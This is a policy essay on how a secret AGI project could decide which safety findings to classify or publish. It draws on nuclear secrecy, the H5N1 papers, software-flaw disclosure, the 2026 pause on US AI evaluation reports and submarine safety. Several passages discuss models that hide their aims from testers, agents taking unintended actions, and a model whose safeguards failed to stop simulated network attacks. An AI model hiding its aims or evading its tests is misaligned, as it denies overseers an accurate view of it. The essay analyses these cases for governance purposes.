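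The guide is harder to apply if the project discovers that a common training step makes models hide their aims, but only in training runs ten times larger than any company has announced. Entry 3 makes the training step unclassified because companies use it. But if the project names the step without mentioning the size, companies will test their smaller models, find nothing and probably ignore the warning. If the project mentions the size, it tells rivals how large its own runs are.

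The project could give the size only to cleared staff at the companies, or say that the fault appears "in larger models than those now on the market". The vaguer wording still reveals that the project is ahead, though not by how much. Rewording entry 3 can't solve this, because the safety finding and the capability finding are the same fact. Someone has to decide whether the warning is worth the disclosure, so the project needs to settle who rules on disputes.

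### Where the guide would break down

Facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the project publishes an incident report about a fault that appeared 60% of the way through a training run. A second report mentions that staff missed the fault for the remaining 36 days, so a reader can work out that the full run took 90 days. A third, about a cooling failure, mentions that the data centre draws 500 megawatts. Running at that power for 90 days uses about 3.9 × 10^15 joules. If the chips perform 5 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, the run took about 2 × 10^27 operations, which is a good clue to the model's strength.

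The rule on compilations would let officials classify all three facts together, but different people would probably approve the reports months apart, and nobody would put the facts together until the last report was out. The project could have an AI system check every proposed release against everything already public, since rivals will do the same. The checks would get stricter as the public record grew, so a safety report that was harmless in the project's first year might be unpublishable in its third.

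Excessive caution is likely to be a more common problem than carelessness. When the Army first used the 1946 guide based on Tolman's work, it blocked publication of anything the guide didn't specifically list as unclassified. Scientists complained that they had meant the guide to give broad guidance and leave the details to expert reviewers, and the Army soon gave way. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 documents for the new Atomic Energy Commission and recommended declassifying more than 1,000 of them. Expert judgment evidently helped, although people may have submitted mostly documents they expected to pass.

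An AGI project would face the Army's problem constantly, because new kinds of safety finding wouldn't match any entry in its guide. If a contractor's engineer thinks an unlisted finding might need protection, she has to treat it as secret and send it to an agency with the authority to classify it, which has 30 days to decide. A 30-day wait is tolerable for a research paper but slow for a warning about a model already in use. Congress has tried to discourage excessive secrecy through the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. But an engineer still risks much less by marking a harmless memo Secret than by giving away a real secret.

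Entries also go out of date. In 1955 the only unclassified facts about the American fusion reactor programme were the government's interest and the locations of the work. By 1959 officials had declassified the whole programme. The Defense Department requires a review of each guide at least every five years, and sooner after a significant change. ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026, so an AGI project would need to review its entries every few months. Dates or events that end secrecy automatically would help when reviewers fell behind.

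A new method can also make an old release more dangerous, as might happen with Goodfire's result on weak activations. The government can reclassify a properly declassified and released fact only if an agency head approves in writing and the information can be recovered without drawing undue attention to it. It could hardly recover a finding that thousands of researchers had downloaded.

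## Who decides what counts as a safety finding

Someone will have to rule on findings that fit no entry in the guide, and on those that fit two entries with opposite answers. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes an independent authority similar to NIST, the US standards agency, with technical expertise, open criteria and public oversight. There are at least five other candidates.

| Body | What it knows | What it wants | Who can overrule it |
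|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own classification officers | The whole finding, but little about who outside needs it | To avoid blame for a leak | The agency's head, an appeals panel, the president |
| An intelligence agency | What rivals already know | An advantage over rivals, including weaknesses it can exploit | The president |
| An interagency board | Whatever its members tell each other | A compromise that its members can accept | The National Security Council, the president |
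| A technical authority such as NIST | How to test a method, if the project gives it access | Standards that people trust and use | The commerce secretary, the president |
| An expert advisory board | The science, plus any secrets that officials choose to share | Mostly open research | Any official who receives its advice |
| A court or Congress | What the agencies tell it | A court wants lawful procedure; members of Congress want safety, but not the blame for helping China | Higher courts; for Congress, also a presidential veto |

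The bodies that know most about the secret work generally have the strongest reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders would give more weight to the public benefit of release, but they depend on insiders for the facts.

### Outside experts and the bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011, an expert board had to decide what to do with two papers that reported a safety finding about H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Until then nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals, so the results gave health officials a good reason to prepare for a pandemic. But the papers also described how to make such a virus.

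The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that could only advise, to review both papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. MDedge's *US Biosecurity Board Synchs WHO H5N1 Flu Papers* reports that the methods sections were the board's main concern. Scientists and health officials who needed the methods were supposed to get them privately.

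Nobody found a workable way to do that. The main legal obstacles appear to have been these:

- Under President Reagan's 1985 directive, the proper means of control was classification, which would have shut out most foreign flu scientists.
- If the methods stayed unclassified, officials had no obvious legal ground for refusing a freedom-of-information request for their copies.
- Export-control law exempted published research, but methods that the authors held back might have lost the exemption. Sending them to a laboratory abroad could then have required a licence.

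The practical problems were just as bad. H5N1 was circulating in countries such as Egypt and Indonesia, so many of the people with the best claim to the methods worked far from any American security office. Someone would have had to hold the full papers, vet each applicant and deal with those who were turned down. The methods probably wouldn't have stayed secret once they were shared that widely. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more good than publishing parts of them quickly.

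Kawaoka and Fouchier also presented new data at that meeting and then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned them both and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the mutations didn't appear to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could improve surveillance, and that redacting it might damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought Fouchier's virus did appear to have both properties, and that surveillance systems were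 too weak to benefit soon.

The health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and the journals published the papers in May and June. One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had planned the March agenda to produce this result. Whether or not he was right, an advisory board can be steered this way because it usually can't choose its own briefings.

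Expertise may not settle such disputes. The eighteen people who split 12–6 had read the same paper and heard the same briefings, but they disagreed about whether the paper described a dangerous virus. Experts would have at least as much trouble agreeing on how much an alignment method would help a rival.

Both sides did agree that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive science with people who had a legitimate need for it. A state AGI project could do this legally by classifying the methods and showing them to people with clearances. But it would run into the same practical problem, because many top AI researchers might be unable to get a clearance. The board also said that officials should spot such dilemmas early in a research project, not when a manuscript is ready. An AGI project could follow this advice by deciding, before it runs an experiment, who will hear about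 the result.

### An interagency board for software flaws

The US government already has a board that chooses between warning the public and keeping an advantage. Government agencies sometimes find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the board decides whether an agency tells the maker, who can then protect every user, or keeps the flaw secret and uses it for hacking.

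The U.S. government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. In November 2017 the White House published a new charter that put the National Security Council in charge. Ten departments and agencies have seats on the review board: the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat.

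The charter lists four kinds of consideration:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether a fix is likely.
- Operations: how useful the flaw is for spying, law enforcement or military action, and whether the agencies have alternatives.
- Industry: how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
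- Foreign relations: how other countries would react.

The board is supposed to favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the secretariat has one business day to notify the members, who have five days to respond. If they can't agree, they vote. If the board decides to release a flaw, an agency has seven business days to disclose it. The board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year, or sooner if criminals or foreign governments start exploiting it. It can also decide to tell only selected organisations about a flaw.

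Few figures are public. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023, including ten flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. It doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept secret, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws were fixed. Officials used to say they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. At that rate, the government would have kept only about three flaws secret while disclosing the 29 new ones in 2023. But if agencies had submitted 300 flaws, 39 disclosures would be a poor record, and the public can't tell which is closer to the truth.

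The process also has gaps. The board doesn't review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, or some that it gets from foreign governments. A similar exemption would do serious harm in an AGI project, which would probably work through private companies and might have allied partners. Between 2010 and 2013, agencies didn't follow the process as its charter required, although the NSA ran its own internal review. Most of the process is still policy, not law. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a critic's warning that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Congress has since required reporting, but not disclosure.

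Thirty-nine disclosures a year is small compared with the number of flaws AI can now find. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 1,587 confirmed serious flaws. By late May 2026, the company had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of them, and only 75 had fixes. Several maintainers asked it to slow down. In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, argue that the expected surge in flaws requires changes to how the government decides which ones to keep secret.

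A board for safety findings would also receive too many memos for ten agencies to debate each one. It would have to rule on whole categories, leave routine cases to the project's staff and take up only the disputes.

### Appeals, courts and Congress

Currently, an engineer who thinks her agency has wrongly classified a safety finding can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Members of the public can also appeal after asking an agency to declassify something. The panel consists of senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, ODNI and the National Security Advisor's staff. It decides by majority vote, so no single agency can block a release, and only the president can reverse its decisions.

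The panel often sides with the people who appeal. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports that by 2015 the panel had reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, including 694 in full. That suggests a lot of needless secrecy, though the documents weren't a random sample. A small group of researchers files most of the appeals, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), and they presumably know which decisions are worth appealing.

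But the panel is very slow. In fiscal 2019 it received 60 appeals, decided 24 and had a backlog of 1,286, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken more than 50 years, even with no new appeals. The backlog was still over 1,200 in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). More than half of those appeals were in the backlog because an agency had missed a deadline.

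The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, issued new procedures that month. The panel may now send overdue cases back to the agency, which can get another year to make its first decision. An outsider could therefore wait two years without anyone ruling on the request. Government staff can appeal sooner. Under the panel's rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, they can appeal if their agency hasn't answered a challenge within 120 days, or an internal appeal within 90. Even so, a company could train and release a model with the same fault while the engineer waited for her agency to respond.

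The panel's most useful feature is that its rulings set precedents, since ISOO (2026) requires agencies to change their classification guides to match. A single ruling that "a model hid its aims from its testers" is unclassified could therefore clear hundreds of memos for release. An AGI project would need a panel that had this power and had to rule within days or weeks.

Courts would help less. Since 1974, judges in freedom-of-information cases have been able to inspect classified documents, but they usually defer to an agency's account of the harm that release would do. A judge who can't evaluate an alignment method has little else to rely on. Suing can also prevent an appeal to the panel, because the rules, as published in the eCFR, bar appeals about information that is the subject of a pending federal case.

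Congress has more power than the courts but is badly suited to individual cases. Both chambers have rules that let them vote to publish classified information over the president's objection, but neither appears to have ever done so. Congress is much better suited to writing general rules, as it did for nuclear secrets in 1946 and 1954. It could require a presumption of release, set deadlines and close gaps like the one that exempts some software flaws from review.

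### Should a security agency decide?

The best argument for letting a security agency decide is that it may know what rivals already have. If the NSA has learned that a Chinese laboratory uses the same alignment method, releasing the method gives that laboratory nothing, and NIST or a panel of professors would have no way of knowing this. Intelligence officers are also used to thinking about how an enemy would combine harmless-looking facts. Involving more people in the decision also increases the risk that someone leaks the finding.

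Security agencies can also produce useful safety advice. In October 2026 the NSA announced ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that their users didn't intend (NSA, 2026). It wrote them with a NIST centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The guidance covers planning for, containing and reporting such incidents, which is close to what an AGI project would want to tell other developers.

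The argument against letting a spy agency decide is that it benefits from weaknesses in other people's security. The NSA's support for a short DES key is an early example. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had designed, and cryptographers soon showed that its designer could have built in a back door. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. The episode also counts against NIST, which is supposed to be the independent alternative.

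A secret decision-maker's mistakes are also hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this point about a June 2026 executive order, under which the NSA's director helps set a classified standard for AI models and decides which models meet it. NIST only advises on the standard, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors because they don't depend on AI developers for money. That would work for judging companies, but the Defense Department sponsors several of these centres, so they would have a conflict of interest in judging an AGI project that the department ran.

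On balance, it seems better for a security agency to advise on releases than to decide them. The agency should tell the deciding body what rivals know and how they could use a finding, and that body should weigh this against the benefits of release.

### A method that also improves performance by 5 percent

Suppose the project finds a way to stop models hiding their aims, and the method also raises test scores by 5 percent. Whoever chooses the test partly decides whether the method counts as a safety finding, because the same 5 percent can reflect very different improvements. A model that goes from 80 to 84 correct answers out of 100 makes a fifth fewer errors, while one that goes from 40 to 42 makes a thirtieth fewer.

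The project's classification officers would almost certainly keep the method secret, because the draft guide classifies such a fix as Secret and officers don't get into trouble for following it. The NSA would probably keep the method secret too, unless it knew that rivals already had it. It might still want to tell a few American companies privately.

An expert board would probably recommend publication by a divided vote. NSABB's standard was that research should circulate freely unless someone could directly misuse it to cause significant harm soon, or the potential harm was too great for any benefit to justify. A 5 percent gain doesn't seem to meet either condition. NIST would want to test the method on freely available models first. If it worked and the gain stayed small, NIST would probably favour publication too, but it might not find out that the gain was much larger on the project's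 own model.

The interagency board is the hardest to predict, because its ruling would depend heavily on whether release is the default. If it were, as it is for software flaws, the defence and intelligence members would have to show an overriding interest in secrecy, and 5 percent probably wouldn't be enough. The board might then release the method after a delay, or to selected companies first. If release weren't the default, those members would only have to raise a doubt to block it.

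A court would probably uphold the agency's decision. Congress would never see the case, but it might have passed a law allowing the release of any method with a capability gain below, say, 3 percent. Researchers who wanted to publish would then look for a test on which the gain was 2 percent, and officials who wanted secrecy would look for one on which it was 10 percent.

An interagency board with a legal presumption of release, a short deadline and access to NIST's measurements seems the best of these arrangements. It would still need to track how much the released methods together improve a rival's models. If each method makes those models 5 percent better and the gains multiply, ten would make them 63 percent better, and a board that considered each method separately might approve all ten.

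## Publishing safety evaluations: the US government's change of course in 2026

A board that relied on NIST's measurements would need NIST to be free to report them. In June 2026, according to press reports, White House officials told the NIST centre that tests AI models to stop publishing its assessments. The models belonged to companies rather than the state, but this is the closest the US government has come to deciding in practice whether to release safety evaluations.

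### What a rival learns from an evaluation

Readers of an evaluation can learn that a danger exists, how far a model has got, how the testers measured it and where its defences are weak. That July, British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that contains all four kinds of information. In one exercise, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and the full attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The findings in this table come from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

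| What readers learn | Finding on Kimi K3 | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A danger exists | It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts | Companies with weak networks, and people who want to attack them |
| How far the model has got | It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 | Officials judging China's progress, and Moonshot |
| How the testers measured it | A second test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser | Researchers who want to repeat the test, and developers who want to train for it |
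| Where defences are weak | Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks | Buyers choosing a model, and hackers choosing one |

Moonshot could have measured much of this itself, since it has the model and the browser test is public. The American scores would have been harder to get, because the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. Moonshot therefore learned roughly how well its rivals' models hack with fewer safeguards. The testers limited this disclosure by giving averages and not naming the American models. The figures are also imprecise, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

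### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

The American testers worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It was created as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden's 2023 executive order and renamed by the Trump administration. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

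By early May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Most of the results seem never to have reached the public. Companies often gave the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and their agreements allowed testing in classified environments. The companies would probably have shared less if they had expected every result to become public.

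Most of the published reports were about Chinese models. The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*) and tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, two months later (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the best American ones (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The main exceptions were the joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the centre and its British counterpart published in late 2024. Findings about American models were therefore rarely published even before anyone ordered them kept secret.

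### The order of 2 June

The administration had begun by removing restrictions on AI developers. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes its change of mind partly to models that got round their guardrails and partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the text with comments by researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank. The order sets up this process:

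1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it. These become "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
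4. The government and the developers together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore end at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The final order expressly creates no licensing requirement. It covers hacking but not biological weapons or other dangers.

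The order does not forbid publishing test results, and it directs the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But James Sanders of CNAS calls the classified process unusual, because evaluators often keep their questions secret but publish their methods and results. He adds that a secret threshold gives officials more freedom to decide which models it covers, and that everyone else has to trust them to decide well.

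### The reported instruction to stop

A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The centre was to continue testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

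The administration doesn't appear to have published the instruction, and its spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans. The instruction's exact scope is therefore unclear.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology, but he asked both officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

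### What the centre still publishes

The centre kept publishing reports on Chinese models. It finished NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July and released the Kimi K3 results on 23 July. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

These reports may have become narrower. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) relies on press reports for this claim, but the full GLM-5.2 report partly supports it. CAISI gives that report's scope as capabilities, security and safeguards, whereas the 2025 report on DeepSeek also covered censorship.

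The centre has also continued to publish work on methods. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. On 24 November it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI systems help people carry out tasks.

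Scale AI, a private partner of the centre, has also published results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test the two developed together, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best got about two thirds. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the test data private so that developers couldn't train on it.

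Since June the centre has published methods and results on Chinese models, but apparently no assessment of a named American model. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### The undisclosed framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. After a meeting with companies on 4 August, reporters learned that the framework would exempt cheaper "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

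Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the group supports rigorous testing but acted because it believes the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products and fears that officials will reward friends and punish critics. In mid-September the White House science office handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two people involved.

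The group then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, despite an agreement with the group in September that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index:

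- The framework, dated 31 July, is seven pages long. The government claims that it is exempt on grounds including national security.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, covers the legal authority for the framework. The government is withholding it as internal advice.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify the trusted partners. The government says that it derived the names from confidential customer lists.

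The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. If Constantin was right in August, they must have classified at least part of the framework later. The 2009 classification order allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. The government wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which doesn't exactly match the wording for either Secret or Top Secret. No court appears to have ruled on these claims yet.

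### Security reasons and objections

Officials have said little in public, so much of the security case comes from unnamed sources or from critics who state it fairly. The *Journal*'s sources said officials were worried about people using advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Spies can use a report that one model is unusually good at hacking to choose which model to steal, and attackers can exploit the weak safeguards described in a report until the developer fixes them. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A secret threshold also prevents a developer from training a model to score just below it.

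These are good reasons to withhold test questions, elicitation methods and unfixed weaknesses. They are weaker reasons to withhold a general result about a model already on sale, because hackers can try the model themselves. They hardly apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, though naming the partners might help an attacker steal a model from one of them.

The Kimi K3 report is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the security case, since hackers could learn from it that the model's safeguards wouldn't stop them. The best defence of publishing it is that the centre can warn an American company privately and wait for a fix, but has little influence over Moonshot. Moonshot was also about to let anyone download the model, and users can usually remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. But publishing only the weaknesses of Chinese models also helps American companies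 sell theirs, and outsiders can't tell how much that mattered to the decision.

Hickok mainly objects that nobody outside the process can check it. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors a role. Companies will presumably learn their own scores, but smaller developers, academics and many of the people defending hospitals and power grids won't know what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust an American intelligence agency to certify AI systems for them. The government could meet part of this objection, without revealing much, by publishing a short summary for each released model that states which dangers it tested for and whether the developer had fixed any serious weaknesses.

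The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the classified benchmark but having federally funded research centres check models first, with the agencies still making the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, though the extra step would take time. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

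Publishing the criteria and using outside assessors both seem sensible, and officials could do both without revealing any test questions. Neither would make more results public, however. Published criteria would let companies and journalists judge whether the government was favouring its friends, while outside assessors would mostly reassure people who already trusted them.

### How far the case applies to a secret AGI project

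When CAISI stopped reporting on American models, the public lost one of several sources of information about them. The companies publish their own safety tests, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute was still publishing detailed results in July, including tests of how well two Chinese models could hack. A secret state project would have no customers and might have no foreign testers, so if officials withheld its results, outsiders would have no other source.

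Officials would also have more to hide, since in 2026 a bad score embarrassed a company and not the government.

The case is much less informative about alignment methods, because the June order concerns hacking ability. The centre could still publish guidance on incidents and evaluation while its results on American models stayed secret, which is mildly encouraging. A project might likewise find it fairly easy to release general advice, but not the details that make the lessons of an incident useful.

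Officials stopped the reports easily, which is a worse sign. The centre had a small budget and no legal duty to publish, and an instruction the public has never seen was apparently enough to stop them. Its director resigned in July, and by November it had no permanent replacement. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An AGI project that relied on NIST to measure its safety findings would therefore need a law requiring NIST to report what it found.

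The June order wouldn't fill this gap, because it applies only to models that a developer plans to release. Companies also use models internally, including for AI research, and Sanders warns that the order could encourage them to keep more models in-house. A secret AGI project might never release a model, in which case even the government's classified testing process would not cover it.

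## Accident lessons from submarines, reactors and nuclear weapons

A secret AGI project that never released a model would still have accidents and near misses, and other developers would need to hear about some of them. Military programmes have had this problem for decades. How much they told outsiders has depended heavily on the level of detail, so it helps to split an incident lesson into three layers:

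- The management practice is what an organisation changes about how people work. For the model that hid its aims, it might be a rule that nobody relies on a test score until a second team has examined the model's internal activity.
- The general cause is a short explanation of what went wrong, such as "the model recognised its tests".
- The technical detail is what an engineer would need to reproduce the fault or fix it, such as the training technique that produced it.

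Secret programmes have usually released management practices most easily and technical detail last, if at all.

### What the US Navy changed after Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the most advanced American submarine of its day, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast. All 129 people aboard died. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction:

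1. At least one joint in the piping failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew couldn't reach the equipment they needed to stop the water.
2. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment. The reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion.
3. The crew tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air. Moisture in the air system froze and blocked the pipes, so the tanks emptied too slowly for the submarine to rise.

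The Navy had already been warned during Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, when inspectors used a new ultrasonic method on 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on condition that they didn't delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were substandard. If the others were no better, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme for submarines. It covers only keeping water out and getting back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. A submarine earns its certificate roughly like this:

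- The Navy writes safety requirements for design, materials, fabrication and testing into its contracts.
- Workers record and sign for each job. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence", and without them it won't certify the work, however well someone did it.
- The contractor and a government supervisor each state formally that the work complies. Auditors then check a sample of the records and the installed equipment.
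- The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, alongside a technical authority and a safety office that don't report to the manager. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves a problem.
- After sea trials, officials review the evidence again before they allow unrestricted operations.

Anyone who opens a certified system has to document the work and show that they restored the system to its certified condition.

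Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. In the forty years between Thresher and Sullivan's testimony it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and Sullivan thought the programme wouldn't have prevented its loss anyway.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those forty years. That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were already getting safer. The Navy appears to have lost only three outside combat between the end of the Second World War and April 1963, including Thresher. At that rate, it would have lost about seven over forty years. The one actual loss is still far fewer, though better designs and training probably explain part of the difference.

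The practice also decayed. In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review found that past success had made people complacent and that they had started treating standards as goals. The Navy had begun checking before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, but Sullivan said the disaster added impetus. A largely secret programme thus learned from a public accident at a civilian agency.

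### How the practices spread

The Navy later helped NASA in return, through an exchange on safety methods that it began in August 2002. NASA (2002), written after numerous meetings and site visits that the Navy hosted, describes the submarine programme. NASA (2003) covers Naval Reactors, the organisation that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Sullivan said that nearly all of the exchange up to then had consisted of the Navy explaining its practices to NASA.

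The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, about six months into the exchange, which was too soon to judge whether the Navy's advice worked. The board that investigated the accident cited SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models and recommended that NASA create an independent authority over technical requirements. Congress also invited the director of Naval Reactors to explain its safety culture, as *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* (Bowman, 2003) records.

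Naval Reactors had already influenced civilian nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share reports of incidents. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. The institute hired many other veterans of the Navy's programme. They brought the programme's habits of training, inspection and personal responsibility without having to disclose the design of a naval reactor.

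The institute shares incident reports among operators but keeps its inspection findings from the public. A secret AGI project could use a similar channel to reach other developers, but they would first have to trust a government that might also be their competitor.

Management practices spread easily because they can be described without revealing technical secrets. Sullivan could describe SUBSAFE to Congress at length without revealing how deep an American submarine dives or how quietly it moves. Naval Reactors also keeps its reactor designs secret while publishing results in annual reports such as *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026).

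### The Thresher records

The Navy was much slower to release the evidence behind its explanation. It testified to Congress about the accident in 1963 and 1964, so the general cause has been known for decades. But Thresher researchers wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute (2020) that only 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony to the Navy's court of inquiry were public. Some of the withheld testimony had originally been given in open court with reporters present.

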